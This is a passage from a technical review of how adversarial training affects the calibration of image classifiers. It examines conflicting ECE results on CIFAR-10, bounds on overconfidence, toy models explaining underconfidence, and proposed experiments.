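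Qin and colleagues' own remedy avoids this problem. It trains on clean images and sorts them into groups by how easily an attack succeeds. Each group $r$ has its own target probability $\tilde{p}_r$ for the correct class, which starts at 1 and changes after each epoch:

$$\tilde{p}_{r} \leftarrow \tilde{p}_{r} - \alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}_r$ and $\mathrm{acc}_r$ are mean confidence and accuracy on held-out images that are similarly easy to attack, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the target by 0.01. If confidence falls below accuracy, the target rises again, to at most 1. Ordinary adversarial training does not include this correction.

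Qin and colleagues improved calibration by using information about which images were fragile. With a version of this method that recomputed the attacks during training, a WideResNet-28-10's ECE on clean images fell from 2.5% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. They also tested a form of adversarial training that teaches the network to be less confident on perturbed images, but it did not reliably improve calibration. Its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with standard training, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, which was worse.

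## Whether the two views measure the same thing

Croce et al. and Grabinski et al. draw opposite conclusions about calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images. They nearly agree on the robust models but disagree on the standard ones.

| Mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images | Robust models | Standard models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 21% | 4% | +17 points |
| Grabinski and colleagues | 19% | 67% | −48 points |

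The difference between 19% and 21% is small compared with the 15-point standard deviation of the robust models' ECE. Both groups took their robust models from the same public ranking, so the figures should be close. Whether adversarial training improves or damages calibration in these studies therefore depends almost entirely on the standard models used for comparison.

### The error rate as a limit on overconfidence

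The error-rate limit applied earlier to the robust models holds for standard ones too. In any bin $B_m$ where mean confidence exceeds accuracy, the contribution to the ECE satisfies

$$\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)=\frac{\text{wrong predictions in } B_m}{n}.$$

Adding up the bins shows that if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most its error rate. The two are equal only if the model gives every prediction a confidence of 1.

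The standard model in the RobustBench study has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, so overconfidence can give it an ECE of at most 5.2%. The reported 4% is within that limit.

The 67% is far above this limit. Grabinski and colleagues list the clean accuracy of every standard counterpart they trained. The 49 CIFAR-10 entries average about 92%, so the average limit is about 8%. Even for the least accurate standard model, at 76.3% accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 23.7%.

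Underconfidence could in principle supply the rest. Call the total contribution of the overconfident bins $E^+$ and that of the underconfident bins $E^-$. *V-ECE* (2026) proves that calibration error splits into two such parts in the two-class case, and for binned ECE the split follows directly from the formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=E^+ + E^-, \qquad \text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}=E^+-E^-.$$

Since $E^+$ cannot exceed the error rate, combining the two equations gives

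$$\text{mean confidence}\;\le\; 2-\text{accuracy}-\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The standard models have an average accuracy of 0.92 and an average ECE of 0.67, so their mean confidence would be at most about 0.41. But Grabinski and colleagues describe these same models as highly confident in both correct and wrong predictions. A few odd models can't explain the average, because the standard deviation is only 0.12.

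A highly confident, accurate CIFAR-10 model therefore cannot have a clean ECE of 0.67 under the usual definition. This conclusion comes from arithmetic on the published figures, not from a published correction.

### Possible sources of the 67% figure

Grabinski and colleagues define ECE as a family of measures with a parameter $p$. In binned form it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p=\Bigl(\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

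The usual ECE has $p=1$. Larger values give more weight to large gaps, and as $p$ goes to infinity, only the bin with the largest gap counts. Neither the paper nor its supplement states which $p$ or how many bins were used for the reported figures.

A larger $p$ raises the limit but is still an unlikely explanation. A gap of at most 1 does not grow when raised to a power above 1, so a model that is overconfident in every bin has an $\mathrm{ECE}_p$ of at most its error rate to the power $1/p$. For an error rate of 5.2%, that limit is 0.23 at $p=2$, and reaching 0.67 would take a $p$ above 7. Such a high $p$ should also have raised the robust models' figure well above their ordinary ECE, but the reported 19% is slightly below what Croce and colleagues found.

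Another clue is that the standard models' figure changes little under attack, although their accuracy falls from about 92% on clean images to below 20% under PGD. A confident model's ECE should be small when the model is nearly always right and large when it is nearly always wrong. A figure that barely changes looks more like a quantity that does not depend on accuracy, such as mean confidence on errors. But that guess fits the robust models poorly, because a mean confidence of 0.19 on errors would be very low for ten-class models, whose confidence cannot fall below 0.1.

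The standard models could also be less confident than usual. Grabinski and colleagues trained them with a weight decay of 0.01, though 0.0005 is common for CIFAR networks, and strong weight decay tends to lower confidence. The standard models' accuracy is also unusual. The standard WideResNet-70-16 reached 87.9% on clean images, a lower accuracy than that of four of the five robust models with the same architecture, some of which had extra training data.

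Low confidence in the baselines is a more plausible explanation on CIFAR-100. The standard models there have an average accuracy of about 73% and a mean ECE of 31%. Overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, which averages about 27%, so at least some of the 31% must come from underconfidence. Under PGD, their mean ECE is 22% and their accuracy is roughly 7% to 13%. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it averages at most about 35% on the attacked images. If the CIFAR-100 figures are ordinary ECEs, robust and standard models may score nearly the same on clean images because both are underconfident.

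None of this identifies the source of the CIFAR-10 figure, and the paper and supplement do not give enough detail to determine it. The place to check is the code and models that the authors released.

If the calculation was faulty, the 19% for robust models is also in doubt, and its closeness to 21% could be a coincidence. Croce and colleagues' temperature results would still be evidence of underconfidence. If the 19% is correct, it supports those results, because the 49 robust CIFAR-10 models in Grabinski and colleagues' data have an average accuracy of about 87%. Overconfidence could then account for at most 13 of the 19 points, and underconfidence would have to account for at least 6.

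### Two meanings of overconfidence

Even if every model's ECE were correct, the two groups would still use the word "overconfidence" differently. Croce and colleagues use it to compare confidence with accuracy, as does *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021).

Grabinski and colleagues look only at $o$, the confidence on errors. They took their definition from *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* by Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), who took it from research on active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. Wenger and colleagues point out that $o$ and its counterpart $u$, the confidence missing from correct predictions, are independent of accuracy and can both be present in the same model.

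With $a$ for accuracy, the identity that links the two senses follows from averaging confidence over correct and wrong predictions:

$$\text{mean confidence}-a=\bigl[(1-u)\,a+o\,(1-a)\bigr]-a=o\,(1-a)-u\,a.$$

An invented pair of models shows how far the two senses can diverge.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 95% | 85% |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.985 | 0.72 |
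| Confidence on errors, $o$ | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Missing confidence when right, $u$ | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| $o\,(1-a)$ | 0.040 | 0.068 |
| $u\,a$ | 0.014 | 0.238 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +2.6 points | −17 points |

The robust model is much less confident when it is wrong, so it is less overconfident by Grabinski and colleagues' definition. Its mean confidence is also 17 points below its accuracy, so Croce and colleagues would call it underconfident. Both descriptions are correct. Correct predictions outnumber errors by more than five to one, so their total shortfall from 100% confidence is larger than the total confidence on errors, which puts mean confidence below accuracy.

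The third row also leaves out each model's error rate. Per 100 images, the standard model makes 5 errors with a combined confidence of 4.0, and the robust one makes 15 with a combined confidence of 6.75. The robust model is less confident per error on average, but its total confidence in wrong answers is higher.

Wenger and colleagues prove that the absolute value of $o(1-a)-ua$ can never exceed the ECE. The standard model in the example therefore has an ECE of at least 2.6 points and the robust one of at least 17. For a perfectly calibrated model the expression must be zero, which means

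$$\frac{o}{u}=\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 85% accuracy, a calibrated model's $o$ is about 5.7 times its $u$. If confidence on errors stayed at 0.45, $u$ would have to be about 0.08, so mean confidence on correct predictions would have to be about 0.92 instead of 0.72. A model with a low $o$ can be well calibrated, but only if its confidence on correct predictions is correspondingly high.

Grabinski and colleagues changed their conclusion in a way that reflects this distinction. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they concluded that adversarial training gives better calibrated models. In the final version, they report the same ECE figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but conclude only that adversarial training produces less overconfident models. This narrower claim concerns confidence on errors, so it does not depend on the disputed 67%.

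### Calibration and ranking

A model can be calibrated, or have low confidence on its errors, without giving its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a two-class problem with equally common classes. A classifier that always answers with confidence 0.5 is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find errors because it is the same for every prediction.

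A model can also be badly underconfident even when its confidence perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a ten-class model is right on 85% of images and gives every correct prediction a confidence of 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups, so the area under the ROC curve is 1. But mean confidence is only 28.5%, so the model is underconfident by 56.5 percentage points.

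Ranking depends only on the order of the confidences. Applying a strictly increasing function, such as squaring, to every confidence preserves their order and therefore the ROC curve, but it can change calibration, $o$ and $u$. Adversarial training could therefore lower $o$ on clean images without making errors easier to spot.

Grabinski and colleagues judged the robust models' balance favourable by comparing each model's mean confidence when right with its mean confidence when wrong. In the invented example, the ratio of confidence when right to confidence when wrong is 1.23 for the standard model and 1.6 for the robust one, which also looks favourable. But two means do not determine how much the distributions overlap, and squaring the confidences can change the ratio of the means without changing how the predictions rank. The ROC curves do measure the overlap, and they were similar for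 robust and standard models on clean images. The precision–recall curves, which also test whether confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, were slightly better for the standard models.

Adversarial training doesn't have to damage the ranking. Grabinski and colleagues report that robust networks ranked clean predictions about as well as the standard baseline when they used a pooling method designed to reduce aliasing, the distortion that appears when a network shrinks its internal image maps too coarsely.

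The same distinction applies to images from classes the network has never seen. Wu and colleagues counted a robust network's uncertainty about such images as an advantage. Croce and colleagues tested whether confidence could separate CIFAR-10 test images from unfamiliar ones, which they took from CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and a collection of textures. ℓ∞ models trained with various robust methods did this worse than models with standard training. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues' robust network was also uncertain about ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and low confidence is of little use for detecting unfamiliar images if familiar ones get low confidence too.

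### A recomputation that could settle the rest

Naming the quantities separately resolves much of the dispute. Robust models can be both less confident in their errors and underconfident overall, and the RobustBench models probably are both. The similar clean ROC curves are consistent with both findings.

It is still unclear whether adversarial training raised or lowered the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images. Someone could answer this without training new networks, because the robust models are public and Grabinski and colleagues released their standard counterparts. Each model would need to classify the 10,000 test images once. The results should include accuracy, mean confidence, $o$, $u$, the area under the ROC curve, and the ECE at $p=1$ for a stated number of bins. Adding standard networks with around 95% accuracy and ordinary weight decay would show whether the released baselines are typical.

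A recomputation on CIFAR-10 would leave some disagreement, because *Soften to Defend* and Obadinma et al. found good calibration in particular adversarially trained networks without relying on the 67%. The remaining differences more likely come from how each group trained its models.

If the standard models are confident, their average ECE should be no more than about 8%. If the 19% figure is also correct, adversarial training raised the ECE by at least 11 points in models of the same architecture. That would be stronger evidence of harm than the RobustBench comparison, which had only one standard model for its ℓ∞ collection. If the 67% figure is correct, however, the standard models' mean confidence must be below about 41%. They would then be severely underconfident, and a comparison with them could not show that adversarial training corrects overconfidence.

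## Why confidence falls on clean images

Most robust models in the RobustBench collection are underconfident on clean images, regardless of the expected calibration error (ECE) of their standard counterparts. The most likely reason is that adversarial training fits confidence to attacked images, which the network misclassifies far more often than clean ones. Researchers have also pointed to the small logits and smoothness of robust networks. Robust networks do have these properties, but neither alone explains why confidence is below accuracy.

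### Training on attacked images and testing on clean ones

Cross-entropy pushes a network towards calibration on the images it trains on, which in adversarial training are attacked images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images but only 50.0% after seven steps of PGD, the attack it had trained against. If it were calibrated on attacked images, its mean confidence on them would be about 50%.

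That alone would not make the network underconfident on clean images, because a network that could distinguish clean images from attacked ones could assign 87% confidence to the first and 50% to the second. But plain adversarial training uses no clean images, and attacked images differ very little from clean ones. If the output changes little between an image and its attacked copy, confidence on the clean image stays near the level appropriate for the attacked one.

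There is good evidence that the output changes little. Wu and colleagues found that PGD changes a robust network's class probabilities far less than a standard network's, even when the attack succeeds. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* includes an attack that uses the full 8/255 budget to raise confidence in the class that the network already predicts, which should leave accuracy unchanged. Across the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence fell from 19 points to 9. An attacker could therefore raise mean confidence by only about 10 points.

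The assumption that the network is calibrated on attacked images is less secure. Training with cross-entropy pushes the network toward calibration on the training images, but a network that trains long enough memorizes many of them and grows more confident. Guo and colleagues described the same overfitting in standard networks. This would explain the rise in confidence that *Soften to Defend* recorded during training, and long training may be why that paper found good calibration on clean images.

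### A model with one feature

A small invented example makes the argument exact. Suppose that each image is a single number $x$ and that there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Within each class, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class are

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}.$$

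Logistic regression models the log-odds as a straight line in $x$. With unlimited data it learns this line and is perfectly calibrated.

Now let an attacker shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$. The most damaging move is towards the other class, from $x$ to $x-y\varepsilon$. The attacked values are again normal with variance $\sigma^2$, but their means are only $y(\mu-\varepsilon)$. The same calculation shows that adversarial training learns

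$$\frac{2(\mu-\varepsilon)x}{\sigma^2}.$$

No function, however flexible, can have a lower worst-case loss than the line above. Any function's worst-case loss is at least its loss under this shift, and the line has the lowest possible loss under it. The shift is also the worst attack on the line, so the line's worst-case loss equals that minimum.

Both lines cross zero at $x=0$, so the two models make the same predictions. The adversarially trained one has a flatter slope, and dividing its log-odds by

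$$T=\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{\mu}=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}$$

restores the correct values. With $\mu=\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this temperature is 0.5, and the two models compare as follows.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Mean confidence on clean data | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Mean confidence under attack | 79.6% | 69.1% |

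Each model is calibrated on the kind of data it trained on. The standard model is overconfident under attack, and the adversarially trained model is underconfident on clean data by more than 10 points. At $x=1$, for example, 88% of clean cases are positive, but the adversarially trained model predicts a 73% probability, which is correct for attacked cases that end up at $x=1$. The attack lowers this model's accuracy by 15 points but its confidence by only about 4 points.

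This illustration leaves out most of what happens in a deep network. It has one feature, two classes, unlimited data, a perfect attack and no weight decay. Adversarial training changes neither clean nor robust accuracy here, whereas in practice it changes both. A single temperature can correct the model exactly only because the distributions are assumed to be normal.

### A proof for two classes

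*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* has a more general argument that does not assume a distribution for the images. Take an image that belongs to class A with probability $z$, and let the network give A the probability $\alpha$. Suppose that an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$, whichever class is correct. The expected loss is then

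$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Without an attacker, $\beta$ is zero and the loss is lowest at $\alpha=z$, which is perfect calibration. With one, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right).$$

The attack moves the best prediction towards one half. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best prediction is 0.74. The predicted class stays the same as long as $\beta$ is below one half, so the network becomes less confident without losing clean accuracy.

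The derivation holds $\beta$ fixed while it varies $\alpha$, although both depend on the same weights. It also treats each image separately, whereas a real network's output at one point has to apply to attacked copies of several nearby images. These simplifications make the formula inaccurate in the one-feature example. At $x=1$, $z$ is 0.88 and the attacker can lower the probability of the positive class by 0.11. The formula then gives an $\alpha$ of 0.80, but the true optimum is 0.73. The derivation therefore correctly predicts that $\alpha$ is below $z$ but underestimates the gap.

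The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. It presents the theory as a guide for research, which seems fair.

### How well the mismatch fits published models

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard allows a rough check. The 39 ℓ∞ models in their calibration study average about 56% robust accuracy and about 87% clean accuracy, with an estimated mean confidence of 66% on clean images. Mean confidence is therefore between the two accuracies and closer to the robust one, as in the one-feature example.

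Comparisons between individual models give much less support to the idea that the mismatch between attacked and clean images determines how underconfident a model is. If it did, the models that lose the most accuracy under attack should be the most underconfident. Among the 15 CIFAR-10 models in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, the correlation between accuracy loss and underconfidence is about −0.1, calculated from the published figures. Two of the WideResNet-28-10 models both lose 24 points of accuracy under attack, but one is underconfident by 10 points and the other by 32. A ResNet-50 that loses 38 points is underconfident by only 9.

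On ImageNet the relationship is reversed. Four ResNets lose 28 to 33 points under attack and are underconfident by 6 points on average. Two ConvNeXts and two Swin transformers, all newer models, lose about 20 points and are underconfident by 17. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt was also underconfident on ImageNet without adversarial training, so part of this difference may have nothing to do with attacks.

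These comparisons are imperfect because the robust accuracies come from test images and from stronger attacks than most of the models trained against, and the models differ in their losses and training data. Still, the comparisons rule out a simple rule for predicting a model's underconfidence from its two accuracies. The mismatch can explain why robust models tend to be underconfident, but something in the training recipe or the architecture has to explain why some are so much more underconfident than others.

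### Smaller logits

Confidence depends on the differences between logits, so an underconfident network must have smaller differences than a calibrated one with the same accuracy. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) asked why adversarial training would shrink these differences, when one might expect it to raise the correct class's logit far above the others and leave an attacker a larger gap to close.

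Their answer starts from an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the true class and $z_j$ that of another class. For a small perturbation, the difference between them changes almost linearly, at a rate that depends on the difference between their gradients. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every colour value in the worst direction at once, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the difference by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1$. The class changes when this exceeds $z_y-z_j$, which gives a threshold of

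$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

Shafahi and colleagues call the numerator the logit gap, although they subtract from the true class's logit rather than the highest one. They call the denominator the gradient gap. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 55.0% of images would survive attacks with a budget of 8/255, and about 56% survived actual attacks. The formula was much less accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it predicted 56.7% for a budget of 0.3 and about 95% survived.

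Adversarial training shrank the logit gap, but it shrank the gradient gap far more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rose. In a made-up example, training cuts the logit gap from 4 to 2 and the gradient gap from 200 to 40. The threshold then rises from 0.02 to 0.05, or from about 5 to 13 levels out of 255, even though the network has become less confident. Adversarial training also shrank the logits themselves, and a stronger training attack shrank them further.

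This describes how a network can become both more robust and less confident. It does not show that robustness requires low confidence, because multiplying every logit by the same number multiplies both gaps and leaves $\varepsilon_L$ unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller logit gap to the training images. Accuracy is lower under attack, so cross-entropy favours smaller gaps that reflect the lower certainty. On this explanation, small logits are a result of the mismatch and not a separate cause of low confidence.

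Their attempts to imitate adversarial training support this reading. Label smoothing replaces the training label with one that spreads some probability over all classes. At the strength they plotted, the true class had a target probability of only 0.325. On its own, label smoothing made an MNIST network slightly less robust, because the logit gap collapsed along with the gradient gap. Logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits, left no robust accuracy in one run without noise. When they added random noise to the training images, the same kind of penalty made networks considerably more robust while the logit gap grew.

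Small gaps do not guarantee robustness, and they do not seem necessary for it. The evidence that they are unnecessary is weaker, since later researchers argued that label smoothing and logit squeezing mostly make attacks harder to run.

### Which images receive high confidence

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, studied the distribution of logits instead of the average. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

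In the standard networks, the highest logit was large for most images and its distribution was nearly symmetric. In the robust networks, it was usually small, with a long tail of higher values. The difference between the two highest logits was most often near zero in the robust CIFAR-10 networks and rarely above 5. With ten classes, a difference of zero gives a confidence of at most 50%, and a difference of 5 gives between 94% and 99%, so the robust networks had low confidence on many images and high confidence on a few.

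Part of the drop in confidence is expected because the robust network is less accurate on clean images. Seguin and colleagues made most of these comparisons at epoch 40 of 200, when the robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 94.5% for the standard one. A calibrated network with the lower accuracy would also have been about 20 points less confident. Later in training, the robust network's logits became large and nearly symmetric on training images but stayed small and skewed on test images. This fits the idea that a network becomes confident about attacked images once it has memorized them, although the gain in confidence carried over only partly to new images.

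Robust and standard networks were also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images within each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the full range. An average of 11.8% of images differed this much between a robust and a standard network, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Robust networks were more confident about objects with a clear outline on a plain background, whereas standard networks were confident about a wider variety of images.

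Shrinking a standard network's logits by a constant factor would not produce this pattern, and neither does the one-feature example, where both models rank every case in the same order. Adding a second feature does produce it. The first feature stays as before, and the second has a mean of $0.4y$ and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second feature predicts the class better than the first, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can cancel it completely. Standard training learns the log-odds $2x_1+20x_2$, while adversarial training ignores the second feature and learns the log-odds $x_1$.

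| Two-feature example | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Mean confidence on clean data | 98.7% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 41% | 69% |

Unlike the simpler version, this one reproduces the loss of clean accuracy and the gain in robustness. It can also reverse how two cases rank by log-odds. In the standard model, a case with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$ has log-odds of 4, and one with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$ has log-odds of 9. In the adversarially trained model, the first has 2 and the second has 0.5. Training on attacked data lowers confidence by 25 points, of which about 15 match the loss of accuracy and the other 10 are underconfidence.

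Seguin and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of a robust network's logits account for its robustness. They trained new networks, on clean images only, to reproduce those logits. Training on the unchanged logits gave a robust accuracy of 30.4%. In another version, they kept the logit values for each image but reassigned them to classes in a standard network's order of preference. This gave a clean accuracy of 87.9% and a robust accuracy of zero. A network can therefore learn from targets with the same low confidence as a robust model's outputs without becoming robust.

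### Smoothness and decision boundaries

Another explanation is geometric. A robust network's output must not change much within the perturbation budget, so the function it computes should be smooth. Suppose the difference between the two highest logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and an image lies at distance $r$ from the decision boundary. The difference is zero on the boundary and therefore at most $Lr$ at the image, so a small $L$ limits confidence.

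Robust networks are smoother. For each of 256 images, Croce and colleagues used PGD to search within 8/255 of the image for the two points with the largest change in output relative to the distance between them. Among the WideResNet-28-10 models, the standard one was the least smooth at every layer. Across a larger set of architectures, smoother models had higher robust accuracy.

But this measure depends on the scale of the outputs. If every logit doubles, the network appears half as smooth, even though it makes the same predictions and resists the same attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore added a version that first rescales each output to length one. On the original measure, two of the most robust models looked comparatively rough in their middle layers, possibly because of their activation function. With rescaling, all the robust models had smoothness values of the same order of magnitude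 at every layer.

The same property limits what smoothness can explain. Multiplying all the logits of a robust network by a positive number $c$ leaves the decision boundary where it was, because two equal logits remain equal. Clean accuracy, exact robust accuracy and the rescaled smoothness measure also stay the same. But confidence changes with $c$, from near its minimum of one divided by the number of classes when $c$ is small enough to near 1 on nearly every image when $c$ is large enough. A smooth function with a well-placed boundary can therefore be underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. Smoothness limits confidence only after something else has fixed the scale of the logits, which in training is mainly the loss and, to a lesser extent, weight decay.

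Some models in RobustBench show that ordinary training can produce resistance to attack without underconfidence. The ℓ∞ model by Ding and colleagues, which was trained to maximise the distance to the decision boundary, has a robust accuracy of 41.4% and is overconfident. Two margin-maximising models in the ℓ2 collection, both with robust accuracies of about 66%, are also overconfident. All three are among the less robust models in their categories, so they don't show that the most robust networks could be overconfident without rescaling.

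Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary. They compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more probable class. They prove that, in any bounded region, the two boundaries lie within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of each other, or within a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. The proof requires that the difference between the class densities grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary.

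The result concerns classifiers that output only a class, so it does not directly apply to confidence. It also applies when the choice of classifier is unrestricted. Morris and colleagues extend it to finite data, but their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the required number of samples would have more than 6,000 digits.

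The theory helps to show that underconfidence is distinct from movement of the decision boundary. In the one-feature example, mean confidence falls by more than 10 points even though the boundary does not move. If adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images without changing the slope of the logits, confidence should rise. Confidence falls because the slope becomes flatter, which Shafahi and colleagues measured.

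### Experiments that would separate the causes

The best-supported explanation is the mismatch between attacked training images and clean test images. It predicts the direction of the effect and explains why the scale of the logits ends up too low for clean images. Its main premise, that outputs change little under attack, agrees with measurements on real networks. The support is still indirect, because none of the studies discussed here was designed to compare a network's calibration on attacked training images with its calibration on clean test images.

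That comparison would take little compute. One could run the training attack on a finished robust network, using both images it trained on and images it has never seen, then find the best temperature for each attacked set and for clean images. If the mismatch is the cause, the best temperature should be close to 1 on attacked training images and below 1 on clean ones. A temperature well below 1 on all three sets would suggest that something lowers confidence everywhere, such as strong weight decay, softened labels or a last layer that limits the logits. The model by Pang and colleagues would probably give this result, since its standard version is also unusually unconfident.

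The effect of smoothness on confidence needs a different test. Training on images with random noise makes a network somewhat smoother and, if the noise is mild, reduces accuracy much less than training on attacks. If smoothness alone lowered confidence, noise-trained networks should also be underconfident. Shafahi and colleagues saw a sign of the opposite on MNIST, where noise alone slightly reduced the gradient gap and widened the logit gap, but they did not measure calibration.

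The most demanding test would mix clean and attacked images in training. Suppose that a share $\kappa$ of the training images is clean and that the network has about the same confidence on both kinds. If it is calibrated on the mixture, its mean confidence $c$ should be

$$c\approx\kappa\,a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,a_{\text{attacked}},$$

where the two $a$'s are its accuracies on clean and attacked images. With accuracies of 87% and 50% and equal shares, confidence should be about 68%, and it should approach clean accuracy as $\kappa$ approaches 1. Smoothness alone gives no such number. If confidence departed from the formula while the network still responded almost identically to clean and attacked images, the mismatch could not be the whole explanation.

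## How the effect varies with perturbation budget and training recipe

If confidence falls because the network fits attacked images, a larger perturbation budget should lower it further. In the one-feature example, the temperature that restores calibration falls linearly as the budget grows. Real networks tend to behave similarly, but choices such as the training labels and the design of the last layer can change confidence much more than the budget does.

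### One recipe at several budgets

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) came closest to a direct test in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They wanted classifiers that resist attacks and are also unsure about unfamiliar images. For comparison, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) without attacks and with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, keeping the rest of the recipe nearly the same. For Restricted ImageNet, which has larger images and merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, the budgets were 1.75 and 3.5. They then searched for the temperature $T$ that gave each network its lowest ECE on 2,000 images.

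| Data set | ECE, no attacks | ECE, smaller budget | ECE, larger budget | Best $T$, no attacks | Best $T$, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.17 | 1.01 |

On all four data sets, the best temperature was lower with adversarial training at the larger budget than with standard training, so adversarial training lowered confidence relative to accuracy. Whether this improved calibration depended on how confident the standard network already was. On CIFAR-100, the standard network was overconfident, the network trained at the smaller budget was close to calibrated, and the one trained at the larger budget was underconfident. On SVHN, the standard network was already calibrated, so lower confidence could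 only worsen calibration.

On CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 1.39 at the smaller budget, so the fall from 1.61 to 1.11 was nearly linear. The trend was less regular on the other data sets. On SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the best temperature was lower at the smaller budget than at the larger one, although with ECEs below 1%, temperature scaling had little to correct. Each setting has only one reported network, so small differences could be due to chance.

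The temperatures in the CIFAR-10 row make every network look more overconfident than it is on the original test images, because Augustin and colleagues chose them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which CIFAR-10 classifiers make more mistakes. The network with a budget of 0.5 was well calibrated on the original images, despite training only on attacked ones. Its ECE there was 1.1% before rescaling, and dividing its logits by 1.11 raised that to 2.2%.

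That result is hard to reconcile with the mismatch explanation. The network classified 90.8% of clean test images correctly and 70.4% under attack, and its mean confidence on clean images was within about one percentage point of its accuracy on them. If it had learned a level of confidence suited to 70% accuracy and kept it on clean images, it would have been far more underconfident. The explanation could still hold if the network was much more accurate on the attacked images it trained on than on attacked test images. Overfitting makes that plausible, but Augustin and colleagues do not report the training accuracy.

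Two models trained on Restricted ImageNet allow a rough test of mixing clean and attacked images in training. Augustin and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of both, while an earlier model with the same budget of 3.5 was trained only on attacked images. The earlier model had a best temperature of 0.88 and an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 1.01 and 1.6% for the model trained on both. This difference is in the direction the mismatch predicts, but the effect is smaller than predicted: both models were nearly calibrated on clean images even though they lost more than 40 points of accuracy under attack.

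The effect also depends on the difficulty of the data. At a budget of 0.5, attacks lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the CIFAR-10 network and by about 26 or 27 points for the CIFAR-100 and SVHN networks. Only the last two were underconfident. The same budget can therefore be more severe on one data set than on another.

### Attack strength at a fixed budget

The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change an image, but not how well the attack searches within that limit. Shafahi and colleagues compared histograms for networks trained with no adversary, a weak one and a strong one, and found that a stronger training attack shrinks the logits further.

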